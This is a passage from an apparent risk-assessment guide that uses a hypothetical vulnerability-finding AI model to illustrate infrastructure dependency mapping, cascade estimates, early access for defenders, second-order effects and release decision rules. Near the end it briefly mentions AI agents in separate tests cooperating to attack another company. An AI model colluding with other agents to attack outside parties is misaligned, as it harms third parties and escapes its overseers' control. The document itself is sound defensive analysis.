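| Attackers use the model | What Auger can do to test systems, and which customers have tried to misuse it | Operators know which flaws they haven't repaired. Intelligence agencies may know who is planning an attack. |
| An operator builds the model into its systems | How often Auger's repairs fail in tests, and what the agent has permission to change | Operators know what a pump does when its controller stops, and whether anyone can still run it by hand. |
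| Many operators rely on the same model | Who its customers are, and which of them get an update at the same time | Operators know how long they can manage without Auger. Governments may know which operators a region could least afford to lose. |
| Data centres draw power for the model | How much electricity its servers use | Data-centre owners know at what voltage a site leaves the grid. Grid operators can estimate how much demand could vanish at once. |

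### Four kinds of connection

An assessor can trace these connections by dependency mapping, which means working out who needs what from whom. A dependency runs one way, while an interdependency runs both ways. A widely used classification comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. Penn State World Campus reproduces their definitions of four kinds of interdependency:

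- Physical: each system needs goods or materials from the other. A railway brings coal to a power station, for example, and the power station supplies the railway with electricity.
- Cyber: a system depends on information that reaches it electronically, such as the signals that control a power grid.
- Geographic: one local event can damage both systems because they are close together. A power line and a data cable under the same bridge don't need each other, but both fail if the bridge collapses.
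- Logical: the systems affect each other in some other way, often through human decisions. When petrol is cheap, more people drive on holiday and the roads fill up.

Infrastructure systems that are close together are exposed to common-cause failure, in which one event disables several of them. Two operators that use the same AI model have a similar weakness, even if they are a thousand miles apart.

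Logical links are the easiest to miss. In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) say that assessors rarely include them and tend to classify them as "human factors". An assessor who looks only for pipes and cables won't find a hospital's rule about when to evacuate, though that rule may determine how far the harm from a water failure spreads.

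### Mapping a small water utility

In this example, the water company with two pumps is Tolley Water, which supplies 10,000 homes and a hospital. Pellworth and Tolley could map Tolley's dependencies in six steps. The first five follow CISA's *Infrastructure Resilience Planning Framework (IRPF)* (2025), which the agency wrote mainly for local and regional governments.

1. Name the function that people need, then list the equipment that provides it. For Tolley the function is safe water at the tap. CISA advises starting with functions because the loss of a pumping station may not matter if the town has another adequate supply.

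2. Rank the equipment by what would happen without it. CISA suggests considering safety, the economy, the service to the public and the effect on the rest of the network. Tolley's pumps come first.

3. List what each important item needs, using all four kinds of link, and name the provider. DHS's *Sector Resilience Report* (2014), from the US Department of Homeland Security, gives a useful starting list. Of 134 water treatment plants that the department surveyed, all needed outside electricity and chemicals, 69% needed communications and 67% needed information technology. The surveys were voluntary and may not represent the whole sector.

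4. Record each backup and how long it lasts. In the same surveys, 87% of the plants had backup power. Their generators could typically keep at least two thirds of operations going for a week without more fuel.

5. Follow the service to the people who use it, and ask how soon they would suffer. DHS found that hospitals could lose nearly all their functions within two hours of losing outside water. About half had a backup supply, but most hospitals expected to lose a third to two thirds of their normal operations while using it.

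6. Look for any provider that appears more than once, on this map or on another operator's.

The finished map might contain these links:

| Kind | Link | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The regional power company supplies electricity for the pumps | A generator with fuel for seven days |
| Physical | One supplier delivers chlorine | Ten days' stock |
| Cyber | Engineers control the pumps with software from a supplier that serves 40 utilities | Two engineers can run the pumps by hand |
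| Cyber | Pellworth's agent repairs flaws in the pump controllers | None |
| Geographic | The power line and the data cable cross the river on the same bridge | The generator can replace the power line, but nothing replaces the cable |
| Logical | The hospital will evacuate if it expects to have no water for more than a day | Water tankers, if the roads are open |

The map shows that Tolley has a storage tank, and DHS says such tanks typically hold enough water for two to five days. Most homes would therefore have water for days after both pumps stopped, although Pellworth had assumed in its analysis of the pumps that the town would lose its water immediately. The hospital stands on a hill above the tank and needs a running pump, so it would have water for only hours. Pellworth should ask Tolley how quickly an engineer could restart one pump by hand, because the hospital's safety depends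 on that.

The sixth step reveals a problem that neither Tolley nor Pellworth could have found alone. The regional power company is also an Auger customer. Tolley doesn't know this, and Pellworth doesn't know who supplies its customers. One bad update could stop Tolley's pumps and cut off its electricity on the same day. The generator would be little help because it can power a pump but can't repair the pump's controller. Pellworth can easily prevent this by updating the two customers on different days.

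### Narrowing the cascading share

Pellworth's engineers couldn't say whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20 successful attacks would cascade. The map suggests that an attack on Tolley alone wouldn't cascade. If the hospital had to evacuate, the attack might cost $20 million, which would be terrible for the town but only a fiftieth of the $1 billion that Pellworth assumed for a cascade. An attack on the control software's supplier is far more worrying because it could reach 40 utilities.

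Pellworth can't map every company that might be attacked, but it can estimate how often attacks hit a supplier that many others depend on. Suppose its engineers review insurers' records of 1,000 successful attacks and find that 30 hit such a supplier. From the backups the suppliers' customers had, the engineers judge that between 10% and 50% of these attacks would spread widely. If all other attacks stay local, the cascading share is between 0.3% (0.03 × 0.10) and 1.5% (0.03 × 0.50).

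| | Before mapping | After mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Share of successes that cascade | 0.1% to 5% | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Added loss a year | $25 million to $269 million | $35 million to $95 million |
| Yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss | 0.5% to 22% | 1.5% to 7% |

The new range depends on attackers choosing their victims much as they did before. With Auger's help, they might go after suppliers that used to be too difficult to attack. If 60 attacks in 1,000 hit such suppliers, the upper end of the range would double to 3%. Some attacks that looked local may also have had links that nobody found. Pellworth should report the 3% case alongside the main range and explain what would make it more likely.

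Collecting the information may be harder than doing the calculations. CISA warns that energy and communications companies may hesitate to discuss their dependencies in a group because they worry about security and legal liability. Their caution is reasonable, since a complete map of those dependencies would be very useful to an attacker. Pellworth could ask each customer privately, and ask only who its main suppliers are, how long its backups last and whether staff can work by hand. It should keep the answers on a machine that no copy of Auger can reach.

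### The CrowdStrike outage

Pellworth can check its guesses about the size of a cascade against real failures. CrowdStrike's security software watches customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update with a defective file that crashed Windows machines and locked people out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages*. The fault didn't affect Mac or Linux machines.

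CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that the outage hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage still grounded commercial flights and interrupted critical hospital care, according to GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024). The percentage of machines that fail is therefore a poor guide to severity. Pellworth's infrastructure customers are 15% of its expected agent customers, but they could account for most of the harm from a bad update.

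CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but recovery took much longer. Although CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many systems were back within hours, the company says it took until 29 July, ten days after the update, for about 99% of its Windows sensors to come back online.

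CrowdStrike relied on tests from March when it sent out the July update. If it had sent the update to a few hundred machines first, the crashes would have been obvious almost at once. Pellworth's plan to update ten customers first should catch a fault like this.

### Data centres that leave the grid

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, power stations briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. A large enough rise can damage equipment or set off further failures.

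On 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed in the eastern US. Automatic controls repeatedly tried to switch the line back on, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains in its *Incident Review* that some data centres count voltage dips and typically switch to backup power after three in a minute. They then stay off the grid until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, including about 1,260 at the third dip.

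The grid's operators hadn't expected this, although the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and caused no serious trouble. After the first device failed, the line's protection and the data centres' protection both worked as designed, but together they caused the problem. Analysts use STPA to find this kind of accident.

A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other parts of the eastern US, reports that a mechanical failure put a line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of these preliminary figures. Demand across its whole grid fell by nearly 4%, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes,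 and PJM reports no significant effect on reliability.

Measured in megawatts, the second wave of losses was 37% as large as the first, so r was about 0.37. If each later wave had kept to that ratio, the total would have reached about 4,700 megawatts. The losses stopped after two waves, so r fell during the cascade.

Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by an engineer who designs power systems for data centres, argues that the sites reacted to the disturbance together because companies had reused the same electrical plans from site to site. Each data centre kept its computers running, so its operator would have recorded the morning as a success.

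PJM's figures don't separate AI from the other work data centres do. If Pellworth's servers use 5 megawatts, that is equal to about 1/760 of the July 2026 loss. Pellworth can ask its data centre at what voltage it disconnects from the grid and whether it counts voltage dips, but only a grid operator can combine the answers from every site. The grid belongs in the risk assessment of a developer that builds its own very large data centres. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for such sites by 31 December 2026, but PJM doesn't expect the rules on staying connected through voltage dips until 2027.

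The CrowdStrike outage and the grid disturbances are better evidence about severity than about likelihood, because all were accidents and none began with an AI model's decision. An attacker could choose a worse moment, such as a heatwave, when the grid has little spare capacity.

### What the US sector assessments left out

A government can see across a whole sector in a way that no company can, so it would be the natural source for the likelihoods that Pellworth lacks. Executive Order 14110, which defined dual-use foundation models, also required federal agencies to assess AI's risks to each infrastructure sector every year. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviews the first round, which covered 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO (the US Government Accountability Office) checked the 17 assessments for six activities:

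| Activity | Assessments that did it fully, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 |
| Identify how the sector uses or might use AI | 17 |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identify safeguards | 16 |
| Match safeguards to risks | 0 |

Only one assessment included the likelihood of any harm. Almost all listed safeguards, but without a level for each risk, the agencies couldn't tell which safeguards mattered most.

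The agencies blamed a 90-day deadline and a lack of data on a fast-changing technology. DHS also hadn't asked for likelihoods in its template. The template sorted risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. Those categories cover the first two routes to infrastructure well, but none is specific to services that many operators share or to data centres' electricity use.

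DHS improved the template in August 2024, though GAO found that it still didn't fully address likelihood. The department agreed to fix this and expected to issue new guidance by 31 March 2025. In January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due, President Trump rescinded the order that required them. A wider review of infrastructure policy then paused the related work. GAO still lists its recommendation as open, and as of February 2026 the estimated completion date was 31 March 2027, two years later than planned.

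GAO didn't say which findings applied to which sector, because the information could be sensitive, so a water company can't learn from the review how well the government has assessed the water sector. For now, Pellworth will have to rely on its own maps and its customers' answers.

### Early access for defenders

A developer can also reduce the risk by letting defenders use a model before attackers can. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the best-known example. On 7 April 2026, the company announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use.

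The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries were joining the project. They included companies in power, water and healthcare, sectors that had few members in the first group. In October Anthropic moved the members into a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

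Anthropic chose the organisations because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good way to find the largest shared suppliers, but it could miss smaller ones. The supplier of Tolley's control software serves 40 utilities. If each has 10,000 homes, an attack on the supplier might affect a million people, a hundredth of Anthropic's figure. Tolley would depend on its suppliers getting access.

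Executive Order 14409 gives more attention to small operators. It directs officials to make access easier, where appropriate, for "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". It also orders a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. These measures are separate from the early access for "trusted partners" in the order's voluntary review procedure.

Giving software owners early access to Auger could substantially reduce the number of successful attacks it adds. Pellworth estimated that attackers with Auger would find an unrepaired flaw 30% of the time. Suppose two months of early access let owners repair enough flaws to cut this to 24%. Auger would then add 8 successful attacks a year instead of 12.5 without safeguards, and 3.2 instead of 5 with them. This reduction depends on owners repairing the flaws they find, and many already have a backlog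 of repairs.

Early access also creates a risk. Suppose Pellworth gave a version of Auger without refusals to 50 partners, and each let 20 employees use it. At the rate Pellworth assumed earlier, it should expect one would-be attacker among these 1,000 new users, with no refusals to stop them. It had expected only 0.2 unstopped attackers among its 2,000 public customers. Limiting each partner to five employees would cut the expected number among partners to 0.25. Anthropic requires partners to meet security standards before they get access, and Pellworth should do the same.

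### Public criteria or secrecy?

The order sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists argues that, as a result, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. It wants NIST to consult NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Without published criteria, a utility that officials pass over can't tell whether its security was too weak, its service was too small, or officials never considered it.

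Selection could also favour companies with good connections. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that stay out of the voluntary framework may find it harder to become trusted partners. That might be a fair way to encourage cooperation, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing the rules.

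Some secrecy is justified. With a list of partners, thieves would know where to look for a powerful model and for records of unrepaired flaws. Officials may choose a partner because secret intelligence suggests that somebody is about to attack it, and they could hardly publish that reason. Publishing detailed security requirements might also help an attacker guess how the partners protect themselves. The order itself makes the government's access to models subject to confidentiality and security rules.

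These reasons justify hiding partners' names, their unrepaired flaws and some security details, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the general criteria. An attacker would gain little from reading that a partner must serve many other operators and keep the model on an isolated network. Anthropic even named its launch partners and explained what it looked for in later ones. The government could publish its criteria, keep the list of partners secret, and tell each rejected applicant privately which requirement it failed. Tolley's software supplier could then fix the problem and apply again.

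## Finding second-order effects and deciding where to stop

Suppose Tolley's software supplier gets early access to Auger and repairs every flaw the model finds. Criminals who had planned to attack the supplier will probably look for an easier target, perhaps a smaller supplier that officials never considered. This shift is a second-order effect because it results from how people respond to what the model does.

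Pellworth's scope statement leaves out anything beyond the first response until the company has a rule for where to stop.

### How people respond to a model

Attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit, and this is the first such case it has seen. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google discovered it and may have prevented the attack.

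Speeding up one step of a process can also make a slower step the bottleneck. If Auger writes 50 repairs a week for a customer whose engineers can check only 20, the customer gets 20 checked repairs a week and the backlog grows by 30. Doubling Auger's output would not make the customer safer, and tired engineers might start approving repairs without reading them.

Rivals respond to both releases and delays. If Pellworth launches in March, a competitor may cut its testing from six weeks to two to catch up. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) warns that companies and countries are in a race without rules and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports President Trump's argument that slowing US laboratories would give China an advantage. An assessor who counts a competitor's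 haste against releasing Auger should also ask what the competitor would do if Pellworth waited.

Finally, people can lose skills or come to depend on a model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of patients before the change and 22% after. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. Tolley could have a similar problem. Its dependency map lists two engineers who can run the pumps by hand, but after three years of leaving the controllers to Auger, one may have retired and the other may be badly out of practice.

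### Three ways to look for these effects

Testing a model reveals few of these responses. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* points out that technical tests "cannot anticipate the many ways that a model might be used" in society. It suggests involving many kinds of people, mapping possible futures, and making plans with set dates to re-evaluate them.

A causal-loop diagram shows what drives what. An arrow gets a plus sign if more of one thing leads to more of the next, and a minus sign if it leads to less. When the arrows form a circle, the assessor counts the minus signs. An odd number makes a balancing loop, which resists change. An even number, or none, makes a reinforcing loop, which feeds on itself. Pellworth might draw these two:

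- Unrepaired flaws → (+) successful attacks → (+) spending on security → (−) unrepaired flaws
- Reports waiting → (+) volunteers who give up → (−) repairs a month → (−) reports waiting

The loop through security spending has one minus sign, so it's balancing. The loop through volunteers has two, so it's reinforcing. A longer queue drives out volunteers, which makes the queue grow faster. The diagram doesn't show how strong or how fast each loop is. Security spending might take a year to help, while volunteers might give up within weeks. The diagram also leaves out anything nobody thought to draw.

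In a scenario exercise, the people affected by the decision act out their responses. Pellworth could invite Tolley's engineer, a hospital manager, an insurer, a volunteer who maintains free software, and a security specialist to play the criminal. It would describe the first month after launch, ask each of them what they would do, and use their answers to describe the sixth month and then the eighteenth. The engineer might reveal that Tolley plans to cancel its maintenance contract, which no engineer at Pellworth would have guessed. But people aren't always good at predicting their own behaviour, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. The exercise also leaves out the responses of anyone who wasn't invited.

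In a staged release, the developer can replace some of this guesswork with measurement by watching how a small group responds before admitting more people. But some effects appear only at scale. If ten customers each send five flaw reports to volunteers, the volunteers may cope well with the 50 reports, but 2,000 customers reporting at the same rate would send them 10,000. Early customers also tend to be more careful than later ones, and a three-month stage is too short to show a loss of skill.

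### AI and software flaws in 2026

The search for software flaws shows several of these effects at once. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by 13 November. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. Another count for 2026 was slightly below 100,000 the next day. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching drives most of what the firm is seeing, but the research group Epoch AI cautions that easier discovery may not explain the whole rise.

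Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of this year's total, a share that hardly changed between June and November. Because the total is growing fast, the number of exploited flaws is too. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, 54% more than the 884 added in all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) warns that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so more will follow.

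Flaws found by AI don't seem especially dangerous in themselves. Of the 1,061 that Garrity could attribute to AI by the middle of the year, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

Large software companies responded by repairing far more. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier, and one Chrome update fixed 433, compared with 11, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Free software often depends on a few maintainers, many of them volunteers, who can't expand their work so easily. Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in free software shows the strain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

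| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Still waiting | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the queue, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

A critical review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found even fewer repairs, with only 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the review counted 4,866 flaws that had been reported but not marked fixed. The ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products, as Cornelißen's *Glasswing*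 (2026) points out, so it understates what the programme has achieved. Even so, on either count, at least seven in eight reported flaws had no known fix.

Finding software flaws used to be the slow part, but now checking them is. By November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, warning that some might be false, which left much of the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. In October, the curl project began handling minor flaws in public so that more people could help, which also lets attackers read about them sooner.

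Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, while anyone who hasn't installed it is still exposed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program than to search for unknown flaws. After an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software, one group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more had joined within a week. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

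An assessor in April 2026 could have predicted that volunteers would fall behind, but it would have been far harder to predict by how much. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cited a specialist forecast of roughly 66,000 recorded flaws for the year. By mid-November, the actual total was already about 50% above that forecast.

### If defenders use Auger too

Pellworth expects 15 successful attacks a year with Auger's safeguards on, 10 of which would happen without Auger. If defenders' use of Auger cuts successful attacks by a fraction d, the total becomes 15 × (1 − d). It falls back to 10 only if d is one third.

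That is a demanding target. Suppose that using Auger halves the success of attacks on an organisation. Two-thirds of the organisations under attack would then have to use it:

| Successful attacks a year | Without Auger | With Auger on sale |
|---|---|---|
| On the two-thirds that use it | 6.7 | 5 |
| On the third that don't | 3.3 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The total hasn't changed, but the organisations without Auger suffer 50% more successful attacks. They may well be the small ones with nobody to check repairs. If attackers also turn away from the better-protected organisations, the others will suffer even more successful attacks.

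Timing matters too, because a criminal can use Auger on the first day, while a defender's repairs may take months. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google executive deSouza (2026) expects AI to make software harder to attack eventually, but warns of a dangerous period before then. Suppose defenders got no benefit from Auger for six months, then used it to cut successful attacks by a third. There would be 7.5 successful attacks in the first half of the year and 5 in the second, for a total of 12.5. That is 2.5 more than if defenders had benefited from the start, and the extra attacks would cost about $35 million. To bring the year's total down to 10, defenders would have to cut successful attacks by two-thirds in the second half.

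### Effects without a release

A model can also have second-order effects while it stays inside the company that built it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

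The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, and its running time grows far more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the current US standards. It expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

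Publishing the findings was enough to make cryptographers and a standards agency review important systems within days, without anyone outside Anthropic needing access to the model. If some organisations had misread the news and stopped replacing their old encryption, they would have stayed exposed for longer, even though the new standards were still sound.

The reaction is also hard to attribute to a single cause. The same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). A security manager who sped up the switch might have been responding to either piece of news or both.

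An assessment that starts at a model's release would miss such effects. Before Pellworth publishes an important finding from Auger, it should ask who will have to act on it, whether they have had a private warning, and how people might misread it.

### Four tests for where to stop

Each response can set off others. If every effect leads to three more, Pellworth would have three effects to study after one step and 243 after five. Its confidence would fall quickly as well. If each link in a chain has a 50% chance of happening, a chain of five has only about a 3% chance. Pellworth could use any of four tests to decide how far to go:

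| Test | Question | An effect on Auger's list that passes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Would a well-informed person expect this? | Volunteers get more reports than they can check | A company can avoid foreseeing an effect by not looking for it |
| Causal closeness | How many other people's decisions come between the model and the harm? | A faulty repair stops a pump | It can exclude misuse, because a criminal has to decide to attack |
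| Severity | How bad could the harm be? | An attack on one supplier cuts off water in 40 towns | Almost any chain can end in disaster if it is long enough |
| Power to act | Could the developer change the outcome? | Tolley's engineers forget how to run the pumps, which a yearly drill could prevent | A company may claim to be powerless |

Pellworth needs more than one test to decide where to stop. If severity were the only test, the analysis would never end. Using only closeness would leave out the attacks that make Auger dangerous.

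### What environmental law can teach

US agencies and courts have faced this problem in environmental law for half a century. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how far such a study must go.

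The project was an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had written a review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the review inadequate, partly because the Board hadn't fully analysed the effects of more drilling in the basin and more refining elsewhere. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court.

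Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if they are foreseeable. The Board had no authority over oil wells or refineries. He added that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choice of where to stop. The other three justices reasoned that the Board's limited power did not allow it to refuse the railway on the grounds of what other people would do with the oil.

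Pellworth shouldn't simply copy this approach. Other public bodies regulate wells and refineries and can study their effects, but the volunteers who receive Auger's reports may be nobody's responsibility. Pellworth is also free not to sell Auger. If it treated every customer's conduct as a separate project, it could ignore criminals altogether.

The case is more useful as an example of how to justify a limit. A reviewer can judge Pellworth's stopping point only if the company records where it stopped and why.

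### Small additions that accumulate

A chain of effects can also run through a series of releases. Suppose every developer accepts a release that adds less than 10% to the number of successful attacks, measured against the models already available. Twelve releases follow over two years, and each adds 8%. Every developer has met the limit, but attacks have risen by a factor of:

1.08^12 ≈ 2.5

Successful attacks have risen from the original 10 a year to 25. Each release became part of the baseline for assessing the next, so no assessment measured the whole increase.

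A fixed reference date makes the increase visible. If everyone also compared the total with the level before the first release and accepted at most 15 attacks a year, the sixth release would exceed the limit by raising the total to about 15.9. The limit seems unfair to the sixth developer, whose model adds no more in percentage terms than the first did. Withholding that model also wouldn't undo the earlier increases.

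Pellworth should therefore report both figures. The marginal risk shows what Pellworth's own decision would change. The total since a fixed date shows regulators and other developers how much risk the whole industry has added, which only a limit covering all developers can control.

Federal environmental regulations addressed this problem for most of the years between 1978 and 2025 by requiring agencies to consider effects that were minor individually but significant together. The White House council that issued the regulations withdrew them in 2025.

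### The objection that the analysis is endless

Critics can say that second-order analysis is mostly guesswork and that an opponent can always demand another link in the causal chain. Kavanaugh complained in his opinion that long environmental reviews have delayed projects and made them more expensive. An AI developer could face the same problem, and delaying a useful model would also keep it from defenders. Pessimists may find it easier to imagine harms than benefits, which would bias the analysis. The July forecast of recorded flaws shows that specialists can badly misjudge even a simple count.

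This argues strongly against following long chains, but only weakly against studying the first few responses. If Pellworth left out the volunteers who receive flaw reports, it would be assuming that they will cope, and the 2026 figures suggest they won't. The company can require customers to check each report without knowing how long the queue will be. It can reduce the bias by examining benefits in the same way, as it did with defenders' use of Auger.

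### A stopping rule for Auger

Pellworth could combine the tests into one rule:

1. Follow the next link only if someone can name who would respond and give a real example of a similar response.
2. Follow it only if the answer could change the release decision, a safeguard or what the company monitors. Cancelling the release counts as a possible change, so Pellworth can't claim to be powerless.
3. If the harm could exceed 50 deaths or $1 billion, go one link further even if the chain has failed step 1 or 2, and ask an outside expert to check it. These figures come from California's definition of a catastrophic risk.
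4. After stopping, write down the next link, an early sign that it is happening, and a date to look for that sign.

Three chains show how the rule works:

| Chain Pellworth follows | Link it leaves out | Reason for stopping | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers send more flaw reports; volunteers fall behind; they discuss minor flaws in public | Attackers combine several minor flaws into a serious attack | Pellworth knows of no similar case | An attack that uses flaws from a public list |
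| Tolley relies on the agent; its engineers lose practice; an outage lasts longer | Fewer people train as pump engineers | The answer wouldn't change any decision about Auger | Customers can't fill engineering jobs |
| A competitor shortens its testing; its model causes an accident | Governments respond with a new law | Pellworth has already gone one link further because of the severity | The competitor announces an earlier launch |

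The first two chains each point to a simple safeguard. Pellworth could require customers to check reports before sending them, and it could ask Tolley to run its pumps by hand once a year. The third chain would normally stop at the competitor's shorter testing, because Pellworth doesn't control that schedule. Considering the extra link might persuade Pellworth to share its test methods with the competitor.

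The rule favours effects that have happened before, so it can miss new ones. Before July 2026, an assessor might have had no example of agents in separate tests cooperating to attack another company, and would have had to rely on the severity exception. But that exception can be abused, because someone who wants to delay a release can claim that almost any chain might cost $1 billion. The outside expert needs the authority to reject any claim with no plausible path behind it.

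The work also takes time. If Pellworth had 12 chains with three links each, and each link took half a day, two people would need nine working days, or about 13 calendar days. Delaying the launch that long would cost about $430,000, based on the earlier figure of $1 million in lost sales for a 30-day delay. This is less than 1% of the $70 million in losses that Auger is expected to add each year.

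Monitoring 12 early signs every three months, at half a day per sign, would take 24 working days a year. Pellworth would have to make this part of somebody's job, or nobody would watch the links it left out.

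## The release decision, outside review and reassessment

Pellworth estimates that Auger, with its safeguards, would add about 5 successful attacks a year and cost the victims about $70 million. To decide whether to release the model, someone has to compare this estimate with a rule, and different rules can lead to different decisions about the same model.

### Four decision rules

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must act, for example by adding safeguards. A limit on absolute risk covers the total risk, including harm that people could cause without the model, while a limit on marginal risk covers only the risk the model adds. A developer can also weigh the risk against the benefits and release the model if the benefits are larger.

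The table applies one invented version of each rule to Auger. It also shows the result if the safeguards block 30% of the added successes instead of 60%, which leaves 8.75 a year rather than 5.

| Rule | Safeguards block 60% | Safeguards block 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: Auger finds fewer than 70 of the 100 planted flaws | 65, so release | 65, so release |
| Absolute risk: at most 15 successful attacks a year in total | 15, so release (just) | 18.75, so don't |
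| Marginal risk: at most 6 added successes a year | 5, so release | 8.75, so don't |
| Benefits: customers save $90 million a year, which must exceed the added loss | $70 million, so release | $122 million, so don't |

The capability threshold gives the same result in both columns because it excludes safeguards. It is useful for deciding when more work is needed, but it is a poor final test for release.

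The other rules also have weaknesses. Pellworth can't guarantee a limit on total attacks, since a rival's release could push the number past 15. A marginal limit lets the total climb through many small additions. Weighing benefits obscures that the people who save money and the people attacked would mostly be different. The $90 million also falls inside the plausible range for the loss, which was $35 million to $95 million after Pellworth mapped its customers' dependencies.

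### What the companies' frameworks use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, uses all four approaches in some form. Two of its four capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. The company must also describe the absolute risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it, but the policy gives no figure for an acceptable risk.

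The most disputable part of Anthropic's policy is its treatment of marginal risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that in the first version, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

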